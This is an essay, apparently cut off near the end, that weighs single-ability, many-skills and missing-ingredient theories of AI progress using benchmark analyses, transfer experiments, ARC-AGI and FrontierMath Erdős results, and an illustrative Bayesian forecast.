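Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would both produce a strong general factor. The "deep" world is an extreme version of the single-ability theory. One ability governs how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. The "contingent" world is an extreme version of the many-skills theory. Models can have many abilities, and improving each one takes completely separate work. Developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things.

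AI systems have differed in how well their skills transfer to untrained tasks. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played better than any human but could do nothing else. Later, language models that had only learned to predict the next word of ordinary web text overtook specialised programs on many language tasks.

A table of benchmark scores would look nearly the same whether progress came from one general ability or from separate spending on every skill, because the scores would rise together in both cases. The essay looked for a difference with a principal component analysis of the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The analysis included benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and filled each gap in the table with a weighted average of its five nearest neighbours in the data. The first component captured about half of the variation. Its main weights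 were all positive and ranged only from 0.19 to 0.30, so it was close to a simple average of the benchmarks.

The second component was barely larger than what random data would produce. It gave positive weights to tests of office work and computer use, and negative weights to video understanding, a visual puzzle test and the hardest FrontierMath problems. The five highest-scoring models on it were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

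The author thinks this is weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on AI agents that write software and had made no similar effort in advanced mathematics, where its models were unexceptional. In a purely deep world, the models' abilities would not have reflected the company's priorities in this way. Lee's later comparison, in which OpenAI's model led in mathematics and Anthropic's in software engineering, fits the same interpretation.

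The component has other possible explanations. It may be chance, since it only just passed the test for chance. Filling in missing scores could have exaggerated it, if different companies' models had gaps on different benchmarks. A harness that suits one company's models would raise their scores on every agent test that used it, and a weakness in reading images would lower a model's score on every vision test, however capable it was otherwise. The author recognised the pattern only after a colleague saw the results, so nobody had predicted it. A forecaster should give the pattern a likelihood ratio only a little above 1.

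The essay proposes a better test: finding an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether scores on it rise with general capability. In the deep world, the strongest models should lead on it too. But outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't tell what is unusual for it. People also pay more attention to benchmarks on which top models do badly, so a search through published tests would turn up too many apparent exceptions.

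### Training in mathematics and testing elsewhere

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by controlling the training themselves. They train a copy of a model in one area, then give the original and the copy the same tests in other areas. Most use either reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful answers, or supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate worked solutions.

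In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 publicly available reasoning models and found that, for most of those that did well in mathematics, the gains had not transferred to other areas. They then trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model, on mathematics alone. A copy trained with reinforcement learning improved from 13% to 56% on the 2024 AIME and did better on all eight tests outside mathematics, including a rise from 30% to 41% in programming. A copy trained to imitate worked solutions also improved in mathematics, but its average on four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions, fell from 46% to 21%.

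Huan and colleagues summarised such results in a transferability index:

$$\text{TI} = \frac{\Delta R_{\text{other}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}} \times 100$$

The model trained by reinforcement learning had an index of about 80 for other kinds of reasoning, which means its average proportional gain (ΔR) on those tests was about four-fifths of its gain in mathematics. But most of the gain on other kinds of reasoning came from ACPBench, a planning test on which the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Without ACPBench, the published scores give an index of about 15.

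In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on the same set of mathematics problems. It scored 54.3% on ACPBench before training, so most of the earlier gain probably came from how the test was run. For example, the untrained model may not have put its answers in the expected form. They also trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. The table gives some of the scores before and after reinforcement learning, in per cent.

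| Test | Qwen3-14B before | Qwen3-14B after | Gemma-3-12B before | Gemma-3-12B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
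| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Qwen improved on eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics, and Gemma improved on four. But Gemma had learned little mathematics, so it had little to transfer.

Some of the losses may be as misleading as the ACPBench gain. The Qwen copy that imitated worked solutions fell from 42% to 0% on one science test but rose from 42% to 56% on GPQA, another science test. It is unlikely to have forgotten its science, and probably stopped answering in the required format. In one ToolUse question, the model had to request facts about axolotls from a database. The original model made one correct request. After mathematical training, the model made the same request, but then invented the rest of the exchange and repeated the request, so the grading program marked its answer wrong.

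Cheng and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses each strategy it already has. They collected 16 answers from each model to each of 240 questions, and the average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. In their account, performance on other tasks improves if the strategies favoured by training also work there, and gets worse if those tasks need a strategy that training has discouraged. This explanation lies between the two theories, because tasks could share strategies without depending on one general ability.

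Two other studies suggest that training can bring out abilities that a model already had. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21% on a mathematics test after training on just eight problems about graphs. Eight problems can't teach much mathematics, and Llama models in the same study improved little outside the area they had trained in. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat prompts improved mathematics and programming almost as much as training on mathematics did. Both kinds of training probably drew on what the model had learned earlier, although a single-ability theorist could interpret the result as remarkable transfer.

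*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) provides better evidence for transfer. Models practised artificial logic problems and then improved on real benchmarks. Problems in a richer logical language produced larger gains, even with the same number of training steps. Practice with the answer format wouldn't easily explain that difference, because the simpler problems should have taught the format just as well. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), Llama 3.1-8B did better on mathematics tests after training on 20,000 artificial programming problems of four kinds than after training on 25,000 real contest problems. Variety seems to matter as well as quantity.

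Mathematics may also be a poor choice for measuring transfer. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained small models in six areas separately, using 1,000 problems for each. Mathematics was among the areas that transferred least. For example, training on mathematics raised scores on simulation problems by 5.0 points, while training on tables of data raised them by 14.6.

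They also estimated transfer during training. A small training step in area *i* changes the model's parameters θ by −η*g*ᵢ, where η is the size of the step and *g*ᵢ is the gradient, the direction in which the error in that area increases fastest. The effect on the error in another area *j* is approximately

$$L_j(\theta - \eta g_i) \approx L_j(\theta) - \eta\,(g_i \cdot g_j)$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, a step that helps with one area also helps with the other. If they are perpendicular, the step has almost no effect on the other area, and if they point in opposite directions, it does harm. In a purely contingent world, the gradients for different areas would all be perpendicular. Yang and colleagues found only small overlaps between areas, which is some evidence for that world, although noise in individual training steps also makes gradients look less alike than they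 are. The overlaps were still useful, since a training schedule that used them scored up to 2.8 points higher than one based only on how much the model was learning in each area.

### Agents in unfamiliar environments

Transfer has been weaker when researchers train models to act over many steps. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each training run used one of five environments, which included a shopping website, a simulated household and a crafting game. Scores rose by an average of 46 points in the training environment and 3 points in the other four. After training in a grid world, the larger model's shopping score fell from 29% to 10%.

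Skills transferred well within a single environment. After practising only easy shopping tasks, the same model improved its score on hard ones from 17% to 78%. A forecaster who hears that an agent "generalises" should therefore ask whether it was tested on new tasks or in a new environment.

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a study from Meta, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found more widespread losses. They trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each in one environment at a time. Success rates rose by 20 to 61 percentage points in the trained environment and fell in 16 of 18 comparisons in other environments. One version's success rate rose by about 24 points at shopping but fell from 26% to 11% at household tasks.

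Training in environments that gave agents a lot of information and required long plans did less damage to their other skills. Training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle about pushing boxes, preserved those skills better than training in a realistic household simulation. Adding irrelevant details to the agents' observations, such as the colour of a wall, raised average success in other environments by between 6% and 43% of its previous level. Even then, the agents did worse than before training in 14 of 15 comparisons.

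*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) found similar limits in robotics. Training with one object in up to 16 scenes improved performance with that object in new scenes by more than 30 points, but the gain didn't carry over to new objects. With eight training tasks, varying the scenes helped more with new scenes, and varying the objects helped more with new objects. Many-skills theorists would expect this pattern.

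Single-ability theorists have a good reply to all these studies. The researchers gave short, narrow training to a small model that was already pretrained. If general ability comes mainly from pretraining, these experiments test the wrong stage. Testing pretraining itself would mean training large models from scratch on different collections of text, which would cost far more.

### Results from larger models

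Developers have reported transfer in larger models, but with fewer controls. Xiaomi trained a 309-billion-parameter model in about 120,000 programming environments, and the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) says the model also improved at other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. The report doesn't compare it with a copy trained for just as long on something else.

The same report describes a "see-saw" effect, in which improving one skill makes others worse. To address this, Xiaomi trained separate specialist models in areas such as search, programming and mathematics, then trained one model to learn from all of them. It would have less need for specialists if it could count on training in one area to produce large gains in others.

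*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning only in programming and search environments did not improve scores on a set of other agent benchmarks, but training on a wide range of artificial agent tasks improved them substantially.

*Skill2Env* (2026) provides some of the strongest recent evidence for transfer. Training Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 1,500 worked examples raised its scores by 4 to 14 points on all seven agent benchmarks tested, and raised the average from 36.6 to 45.0. The examples came from environments built around general skills, and the benchmarks differed in subject and format. So few examples could hardly have covered each benchmark separately, which is evidence against a purely contingent world. A many-skills theorist can still reply that the designers chose skills that many agent tasks share.

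*Agent-World* (2026) found that scores on four tests of tool use rose steadily as the number of training environments increased from zero to about 2,000. This result is harder to interpret because more environments could strengthen a general skill, but they also make it more likely that one of them resembles one of the tests.

### Time horizons in different areas

METR has compared progress across areas without controlling anyone's training. Its software time horizons had doubled every four to seven months, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) asked whether other areas showed similar trends. It used nine existing benchmarks and, for most of them, a logistic curve:

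$$p = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log_2 \frac{h}{t}\right)$$

Here p is the probability that a model completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With METR's typical β of 0.6, a model has a 50% chance on a task as long as its horizon and about a 35% chance on one twice as long. For many benchmarks, METR had only the published overall score, so it had to assume a β of 0.6 to work out the horizon.

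| Area | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific questions, contest mathematics and programming | About 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |

METR also tested video understanding, but longer videos were barely harder for models, so time horizon wasn't a very meaningful measure there. Its regularly updated page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, still reports similar exponential trends in other areas, with very different horizons. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

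Similar rates of progress in programming, mathematics and computer use don't show that skills transfer between them, because a shared cause such as growing budgets could improve each one separately. METR adds that benchmark tasks are usually cheap to run and mark, which makes them easy to train for, and that researchers may choose areas where they expect progress soon.

The large gaps between areas don't rule out a single ability either. The paper introducing one computer-use benchmark attributes 75% of the failures examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, and a capable model with poor mouse control would still fail. The timing of improvements would be more informative. If computer-use horizons had risen soon after a breakthrough in programming, before anyone trained models to use computers, that would suggest transfer. But METR's comparison doesn't include what developers trained models to do,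 or when.

### How to judge a claim of transfer

A forecaster can ask these questions about any new claim:

1. How different are the test tasks from the training? Liu and colleagues distinguish between practising on Amazon and then shopping on eBay, and practising shopping and then solving mathematics problems. They say that much of the evidence that reinforcement learning generalises is of the first kind.
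2. Did the researchers test the original model with the same prompts and harness?
3. Could the model simply have learned the answer format? In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model practised finding counterexamples to mathematical claims and then improved on four standard reasoning tests. Its training had included no questions from those tests and no practice with their answer formats, which makes the transfer more credible.
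4. Would unrelated training have produced the same gain? A copy trained on chat prompts or a handful of examples would help to answer this.
5. How large is the gain compared with the gain in the trained area, and does one test account for most of it?
6. Did any other scores fall, and did they keep falling? In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), longer training in mathematics widened the gap between gains in mathematics and losses elsewhere.
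7. Does the result hold for a different family of models?
8. Can anyone outside the company check what the model trained on?

### The twelve areas and the developers' budgets

The forecaster can't retrain the leading models, so she looks for indirect evidence. She asks whether the biggest gains among her twelve areas came in those where developers had invested most. Before checking, she writes down how likely this pattern is under each theory. All figures are illustrative.

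If one ability lies behind most scores, extra spending on an area should matter less, so she chooses 0.3. The many-skills theory predicts the pattern, but spending is only a rough measure of useful training, so she chooses 0.6. She also chooses 0.6 for the missing-ingredient theory, which also expects current methods to do best where developers have trained for the task. She then finds that the models' strengths did follow the investment.

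| Theory | Probability before | Probability of this pattern | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-ability | 0.42 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Many-skills | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| Missing-ingredient | 0.18 | 0.6 | 0.22 |

The last column comes from unrounded figures. She doesn't count the twelve rises again, because the new evidence is about which scores rose most. She had read most of the published transfer experiments before she set her priors, so she leaves those experiments out of the calculation. If strengths had not followed investment, the same method would have raised her probability for the single-ability theory from 0.42 to 0.56.

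A likelihood ratio of 2 against the single-ability theory is modest, partly because developers may spend more in areas where their models are already improving, since those products sell. This would produce the same pattern even if one ability caused all the gains. Evidence that the spending came first would justify a larger ratio.

The pattern was equally probable under the many-skills and missing-ingredient theories, so it doesn't favor either one over the other. Both became more probable as the single-ability theory became less probable, and the many-skills theory is still about 2.3 times as probable as the missing-ingredient theory. To distinguish between those two, she needs results on problems unlike anything in the training data.

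## Test performance on unfamiliar problems

Performance on unfamiliar problems can distinguish the many-skills theory from the missing-ingredient theory, but such problems are hard to find because developers train their models on much of the public web. Researchers look for them among newly designed puzzles and unanswered questions.

### From many tasks to new ones

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, two researchers who worry about the dangers of advanced AI, debated how much we can infer about AI's performance on new tasks from its progress on familiar ones. Demski put the probability of AGI by 2030 at about 60%, according to Benson-Tilsen. Benson-Tilsen thought the AI companies' existing line of work had less than a 4% chance of producing it by then.

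Benson-Tilsen thought people with Demski's view were arguing that because the list of tasks AI systems can do keeps growing, current research will soon produce systems that succeed on truly novel tasks, though today's systems may still do much worse on them. He asked what justified that inference. Someone might believe that the newly performed tasks have been getting more novel, or that AI can help human researchers build a creative successor without being creative itself, but these are separate claims that need separate evidence.

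His demand is reasonable. A tourist who learns ten phrases a day can order in more and more restaurants, but that trend doesn't show when she will be able to hold a conversation. Demski encountered this problem in 2025, when language models explained textbook category theory, a branch of mathematics, without any errors he could find, but made basic mistakes when he asked them to apply it in a slightly new way. He had not yet tried this with reasoning models.

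Demski first compared GPT-1 with a primary-school pupil and Claude 3 Opus with a graduate student, and said it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped at about human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that models learn from human writing, so human level is a natural place for progress to stop. Demski accepted that this refuted his argument as stated.

He then pointed to changes in training. A model that only imitates text can at best match what people write. In 2022 OpenAI added training on human judgements of answers, which raised the limit to what people can recognise as good. Reasoning models, introduced in 2024, also learn from rewards for answers that a computer can check, including answers better than any person's. This answers the objection about human data well, but it is a weaker reason to expect success on novel problems. Computers can check only some kinds of work, and two useful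 changes in training don't show that a third will supply whatever is still missing.

Demski next disputed Benson-Tilsen's claim that models need far more examples than people do. He had changed his mind about this after reading about the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train language models on roughly as much language as a person learns from. Some of these models matched GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Benson-Tilsen objected that GPT-2 was much worse than current models. The BabyLM result does refute the specific claim that transformers cannot learn language from a human-sized amount of data. Demski's suggestion that the same approach could reach GPT-4's level with a bigger budget was speculation.

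Finally, Demski argued that AI doesn't need every human ability to advance quickly. If it keeps improving at the programming and research tasks involved in building AI, it can speed up the search for the rest, and researchers who fail can try again. Benson-Tilsen doubted that spare time produces deep ideas, which most researchers never have, and that the companies were looking for the right ones. METR later found that AI assistance had accelerated Anthropic's progress, which supports Demski's claim about speed. But METR measured the acceleration in benchmark scores, and Benson-Tilsen had never denied that companies could do more of what they were already doing.

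Benson-Tilsen's argument for his own view also has a gap. He argued that general intelligence probably needs several algorithmic ideas, that there is little evidence we have most of them, and that we should therefore spread our expectations over a long period. Not knowing how many ideas are missing is a reason to spread expectations widely, but a figure below 4% is a confident forecast, so his demand for justification applies to it too.

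Demski said one crux was whether the training data, and the kinds of models developers are likely to build soon, contain enough of what makes people intelligent. Benson-Tilsen thought they did not, because mathematicians publish finished proofs and leave out nearly all the false starts. Reinforcement learning partly addresses this problem, since a model produces its own false starts and learns which to abandon. Demski also asked Benson-Tilsen for concrete predictions and suggested a benchmark of analogies, perhaps like the ARC-AGI puzzles. Benson-Tilsen later argued that AI training mostly rewards short tasks, while evolution selected brains for how well they worked over a whole lifetime.

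### Skill and the efficiency of learning

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles around the difference between having a skill and acquiring one efficiently. Suppose two people play a card game equally well, but one needed ten games to learn it and the other needed ten thousand. The first is the more efficient learner, but both would score the same on a test of skill. A developer can also raise an AI's skill by paying for more practice, so Chollet thinks high scores on familiar tasks are poor evidence of intelligence.

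In his 2019 account, a system is more intelligent if it can handle situations further from its experience, and less intelligent if it needed more built-in knowledge or practice to do so. ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded, defines AGI similarly in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

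Chollet released the first version, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule changes with every task, so memorising old answers should not help. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

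Language models did badly on ARC-AGI for five years. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, scored 75% at about $200 per task and 88% at more than $1,000. Chollet accepted at the time that o3 could adapt to new tasks, unlike earlier GPT models, but he didn't think it was AGI because it still failed some very easy ones. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro matched the 75% score within a year for 49 cents per task, about one four-hundredth of the cost.

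A high score on ARC-AGI-1 doesn't require broad ability. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with only 75 million parameters, trained solely on ARC data. Training the model and producing its answers took a little over four hours on one graphics processor. It scored about 76% on ARC-AGI-1's public tasks but only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder second version. Its designers had built in the two-dimensional layout of the grids and supplied many altered copies of the examples, so much of the relevant knowledge came from people.

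ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, was designed to be hard for the new reasoning models but easy for people. At least two untrained members of the public solved each task. Some researchers treated the models' low scores as a sign that neural networks needed help from explicit symbolic reasoning. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program with no neural network that scored 13% on the public tasks at a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest, the program scored 31.5% on the contest leaderboard, so symbolic search clearly added something to that system. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026, so large language models did not need a separate symbolic program to do well.

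The third version replaced the grids with simple video games. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) describes turn-based games without instructions, in which players must explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play them, and people could solve every game. The score also depends on how many actions a model takes. According to The Decoder, the scoring formula squares the ratio of human actions to model actions, so a model that needs twice as many actions as people would get about a quarter of the marks. Leading models all scored below 1% when the test launched in March 2026.

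On the standard harness, the record then rose to 7.8% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.2% with Claude Opus 5 and 62.7% with GPT-6 Astra in September. In July, Alberto said in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that 7.8% was terribly low compared with people's scores but about 20 times GPT-5.5's score, and that extending the line on the chart would put the end of the test within the year. That simple extrapolation turned out to be more accurate than any argument based on what the models seemed to lack.

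People disagreed most about the jump to 30.2%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize credited stronger reasoning. Opus 5 had solved five games that no model had solved before, and had written out the rules as algebra. But Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. One check is Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, where Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor than on ARC-AGI-3 and only tied with two other models. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on games of the same type, which would favour the many-skills theory. However, two puzzles are a small sample, and Witness can't show whether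 Anthropic trained the model on such games.

A late-October change to a broader index, Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, raised a similar doubt. Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis added many secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks, and the scores of Chinese open models fell by tens of per cent overnight. Part of those models' earlier scores may have come from familiarity with public tests. The models may also just be weaker at hard tasks, and the newspaper says the new set-up suits expensive American models.

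### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% came from different harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The second harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense the record when it gets too long. ARC Prize ran both on unpublished games, with several settings for how long the model reasons.

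| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did well at every setting when its earlier reasoning was preserved, so most of its difficulty on the standard harness seems to have come from losing that reasoning. The dip at the "low" setting is odd and suggests that the standard score depends on more than how well the model reasons.

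Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage made this comparison. On the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. OpenAI had already complained about that harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game when it could keep its reasoning, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

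Some harnesses contain so much human knowledge of the games that their scores are weak evidence about the model. Testers working with Duke University gave Claude Opus 4.6 a harness that people had built for one game. The Decoder reports that it scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a score of 95.3% on the public games for another harness, into which ARC Prize deliberately put as much human insight as it could. The Provider Adapter, by contrast, is like letting a person remember what they were thinking a minute ago, and nothing in it is specific to the games.

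Each theory can explain the gap between Astra's scores, so the gap alone shouldn't much change a forecaster's confidence in any of them. Single-ability theorists can say that 99.9% shows the model's real ability and that the standard harness kept it from using that ability, though they have to explain why such an able system kept such inadequate notes. Many-skills theorists can say that note-keeping is a separate skill, which OpenAI had less reason to train because its products preserve the model's reasoning automatically. For missing-ingredient theorists, the gap may mean that the missing ingredient is memory and that software now supplies it.

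The scores matter more than the gap. If a system lacked what it needed to learn unfamiliar rules, a score of 62.7% on hidden games would be surprising, and 99.9% with general-purpose memory would be even more surprising. Before the launch, ARC Prize predicted that AI would need many more actions than people, even in games it solved. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at its maximum setting used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize acknowledged that its prediction had been wrong.

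Missing-ingredient theorists can still fairly reply that counting actions measures how much experience Astra needed within a game, but not how much it had beforehand. Chollet's measure counts both. Astra may have trained on thousands of similar games, while the human players had only everyday experience and whatever games they had happened to play. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, and none lasts long enough to test whether a system can keep learning for months.

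### Problems that nobody had solved

Open research problems are unfamiliar in a stronger sense, because nobody has written down a solution that a model could have memorised. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested AI on 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who maintains the catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose the ones he thought hardest and most interesting from the 652 still open in August 2026. A model had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

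In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five models each attempted 68 problems once, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. One of Astra's solutions was a counterexample that cost $218 and took 15 hours, and the other was a proof that cost $247 and took 16 hours.

Epoch then made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, and Astra solved three more problems, for a total of five. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000. Astra solved the original two problems every time it tried them, ten times in all. It made 172 attempts at the other 63 problems, trying most of them two to five times, and solved none. Success therefore depended much more on the problem than on luck.

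By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions were among the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month, but these don't count towards any model's score because OpenAI did not work within Epoch's limits. Astra's 3% score also doesn't measure what it could do with ordinary written proofs. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem earlier, its written proof took 18 pages and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result that the written proof could cite.

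Astra's successes are stronger evidence than its failures. A system that could only repeat its training data would not solve any of these problems, and Astra solved two on a fixed budget. Its failure on the other 66 is weak evidence that it lacks some human ability, since human mathematicians had not solved them either. The successes are still compatible with Benson-Tilsen's view, because a proof can be new while combining other people's ideas. Choosing the right field for a problem is a large part of mathematical creativity, though a smaller part than inventing the field. Quanta Magazine describes an AI solution that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, and within days related techniques had helped to solve other important problems.

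People also chose the problems. In August OpenAI announced that Astra had made ten advances in mathematics. Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (2026), observed that often the only barrier to a result is asking the right question. Once people knew what Astra had proved, they got two older models to prove one of those results in an ordinary chat. The older models evidently had more ability than anyone had drawn out of them, but they needed a person or a stronger model to direct them to the right problem.

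Agents have done worse at research with less definite goals. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished AI papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly. Missing-ingredient theorists would expect competent execution and poor research. Many-skills theorists would too, because developers can't easily reward a model for judgement that no computer can mark. Two cases are very few, though, and both models are older than Astra.

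### Which results outsiders have checked

Some of these results come from independent tests and others from companies with something to sell.

| Result | Who ran the test | How far others can rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Astra's 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | ARC Prize | Independent test on unpublished games |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's tripled ARC-AGI-3 score | OpenAI | The company's own run, in its own harness |
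| Two of 68 Erdős problems | Epoch AI | Fixed budget, and a computer checked the proofs |
| More than 700 proofs in October | OpenAI | Outsiders can check the Lean proofs, but not how many attempts failed |
| 76% on ARC-AGI-1 by a tiny model | Cognizant | The company's own figure, on public tasks |

Firms that sell AI tools also claim near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3. Strands Agents says Claude Opus 5 solved every level in its harness, which gave the model basic tools for searching files and running code. The firm has published the harness's code, but ARC Prize did not run the test.

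Even a proof in Lean needs some human checking, because the computer confirms only that the proof establishes the statement as written. A person has to confirm that this is the statement mathematicians care about. Epoch took 50 of its 68 statements from a library that Google DeepMind maintains, had an AI system write the other 18, and asked Bloom to review those.

### When a sceptic changes the test

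ARC Prize called Astra's result "a noticeable step-function change" and a sign of real progress towards generalisation, but did not claim that Astra was AGI. Its next tests may cover open-ended innovation and whether AI can improve itself. ARC Prize had said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it broke no promise, although critics accuse sceptics who make such moves of shifting the goalposts.

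But ARC Prize can't treat the test as important only when models fail. In August 2025, when models were doing badly on three early games, its *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) opened with "New ideas still needed." If failure on those games was evidence that models lacked something, success has to be evidence that they don't. ARC Prize could reply that OpenAI has since found the new ideas. That may be true, since OpenAI doesn't publish its methods in full, but the theory can't be tested unless it specifies a date. The claim that methods in use in August 2025 lacked something is weaker than the claim that language models always will. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet made the stronger claim in a podcast interview, calling language models a dead end on the way to AGI (Afifi-Sabet, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). Astra's scores count against that claim much more than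 against the dated one.

Low scores on a new test are also weak evidence. Designers keep the tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, so scores on a new version of ARC-AGI will start low whichever theory is true. How long the scores stay low is more informative. It took about five years for a model to come close to human scores on ARC-AGI-1. Models passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2 in well under two years and reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in six months. That trend favours theories in which current methods can keep producing progress, although developers had more reason to train for each version as the series became famous.

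Sceptics can fairly revise a test if they stated the distinction behind the revision before seeing the result. Demski cited an experiment in which a model saw only the inputs and outputs of an unnamed computer function and could sometimes write out the function's code. Benson-Tilsen dismissed this as attaching a name to ideas the model already had. Demski felt that Benson-Tilsen was retreating to whatever AI couldn't yet do. But Benson-Tilsen had said earlier in the exchange that children form the concept of a chair before they learn the word, and that forming the concept was the part that mattered, so he didn't invent the distinction to excuse the result. The distinction's weakness is that he described no experiment that a model could pass.

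He also argued that when AI does something impressive, people conclude that the system is more intelligent than they thought, but forget to conclude that the task needed less intelligence than they thought. Both conclusions can be right. A forecaster can allow for both by estimating how likely a system without the missing ingredient is to pass the test. She should make this estimate before seeing the result, because raising it only after the system has passed would protect the theory from evidence against it.

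### An unfamiliar test for the forecaster

The forecaster can't use ARC-AGI-3, because she knew Astra's scores when she set her priors. So she asks a colleague to design new puzzles in an unpublished format and keep them off the web. A model will pass if it does at least as well as the median untrained adult, using general-purpose software with no hints about the puzzles. She writes down her likelihoods before seeing any results. All figures are illustrative.

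The model passes the test. She had given this result a probability of 0.7 under the single-ability theory, since a general ability should extend to new problems but may not yet match people on these puzzles. She had given it 0.4 under the many-skills theory, because skills such as exploring and planning might cover part of the test, and 0.1 under the missing-ingredient theory, because the puzzles might be more familiar than they look.

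| Theory | Probability before | Probability of a pass | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-ability | 0.2687 | 0.7 | 0.455 |
| Many-skills | 0.5075 | 0.4 | 0.491 |
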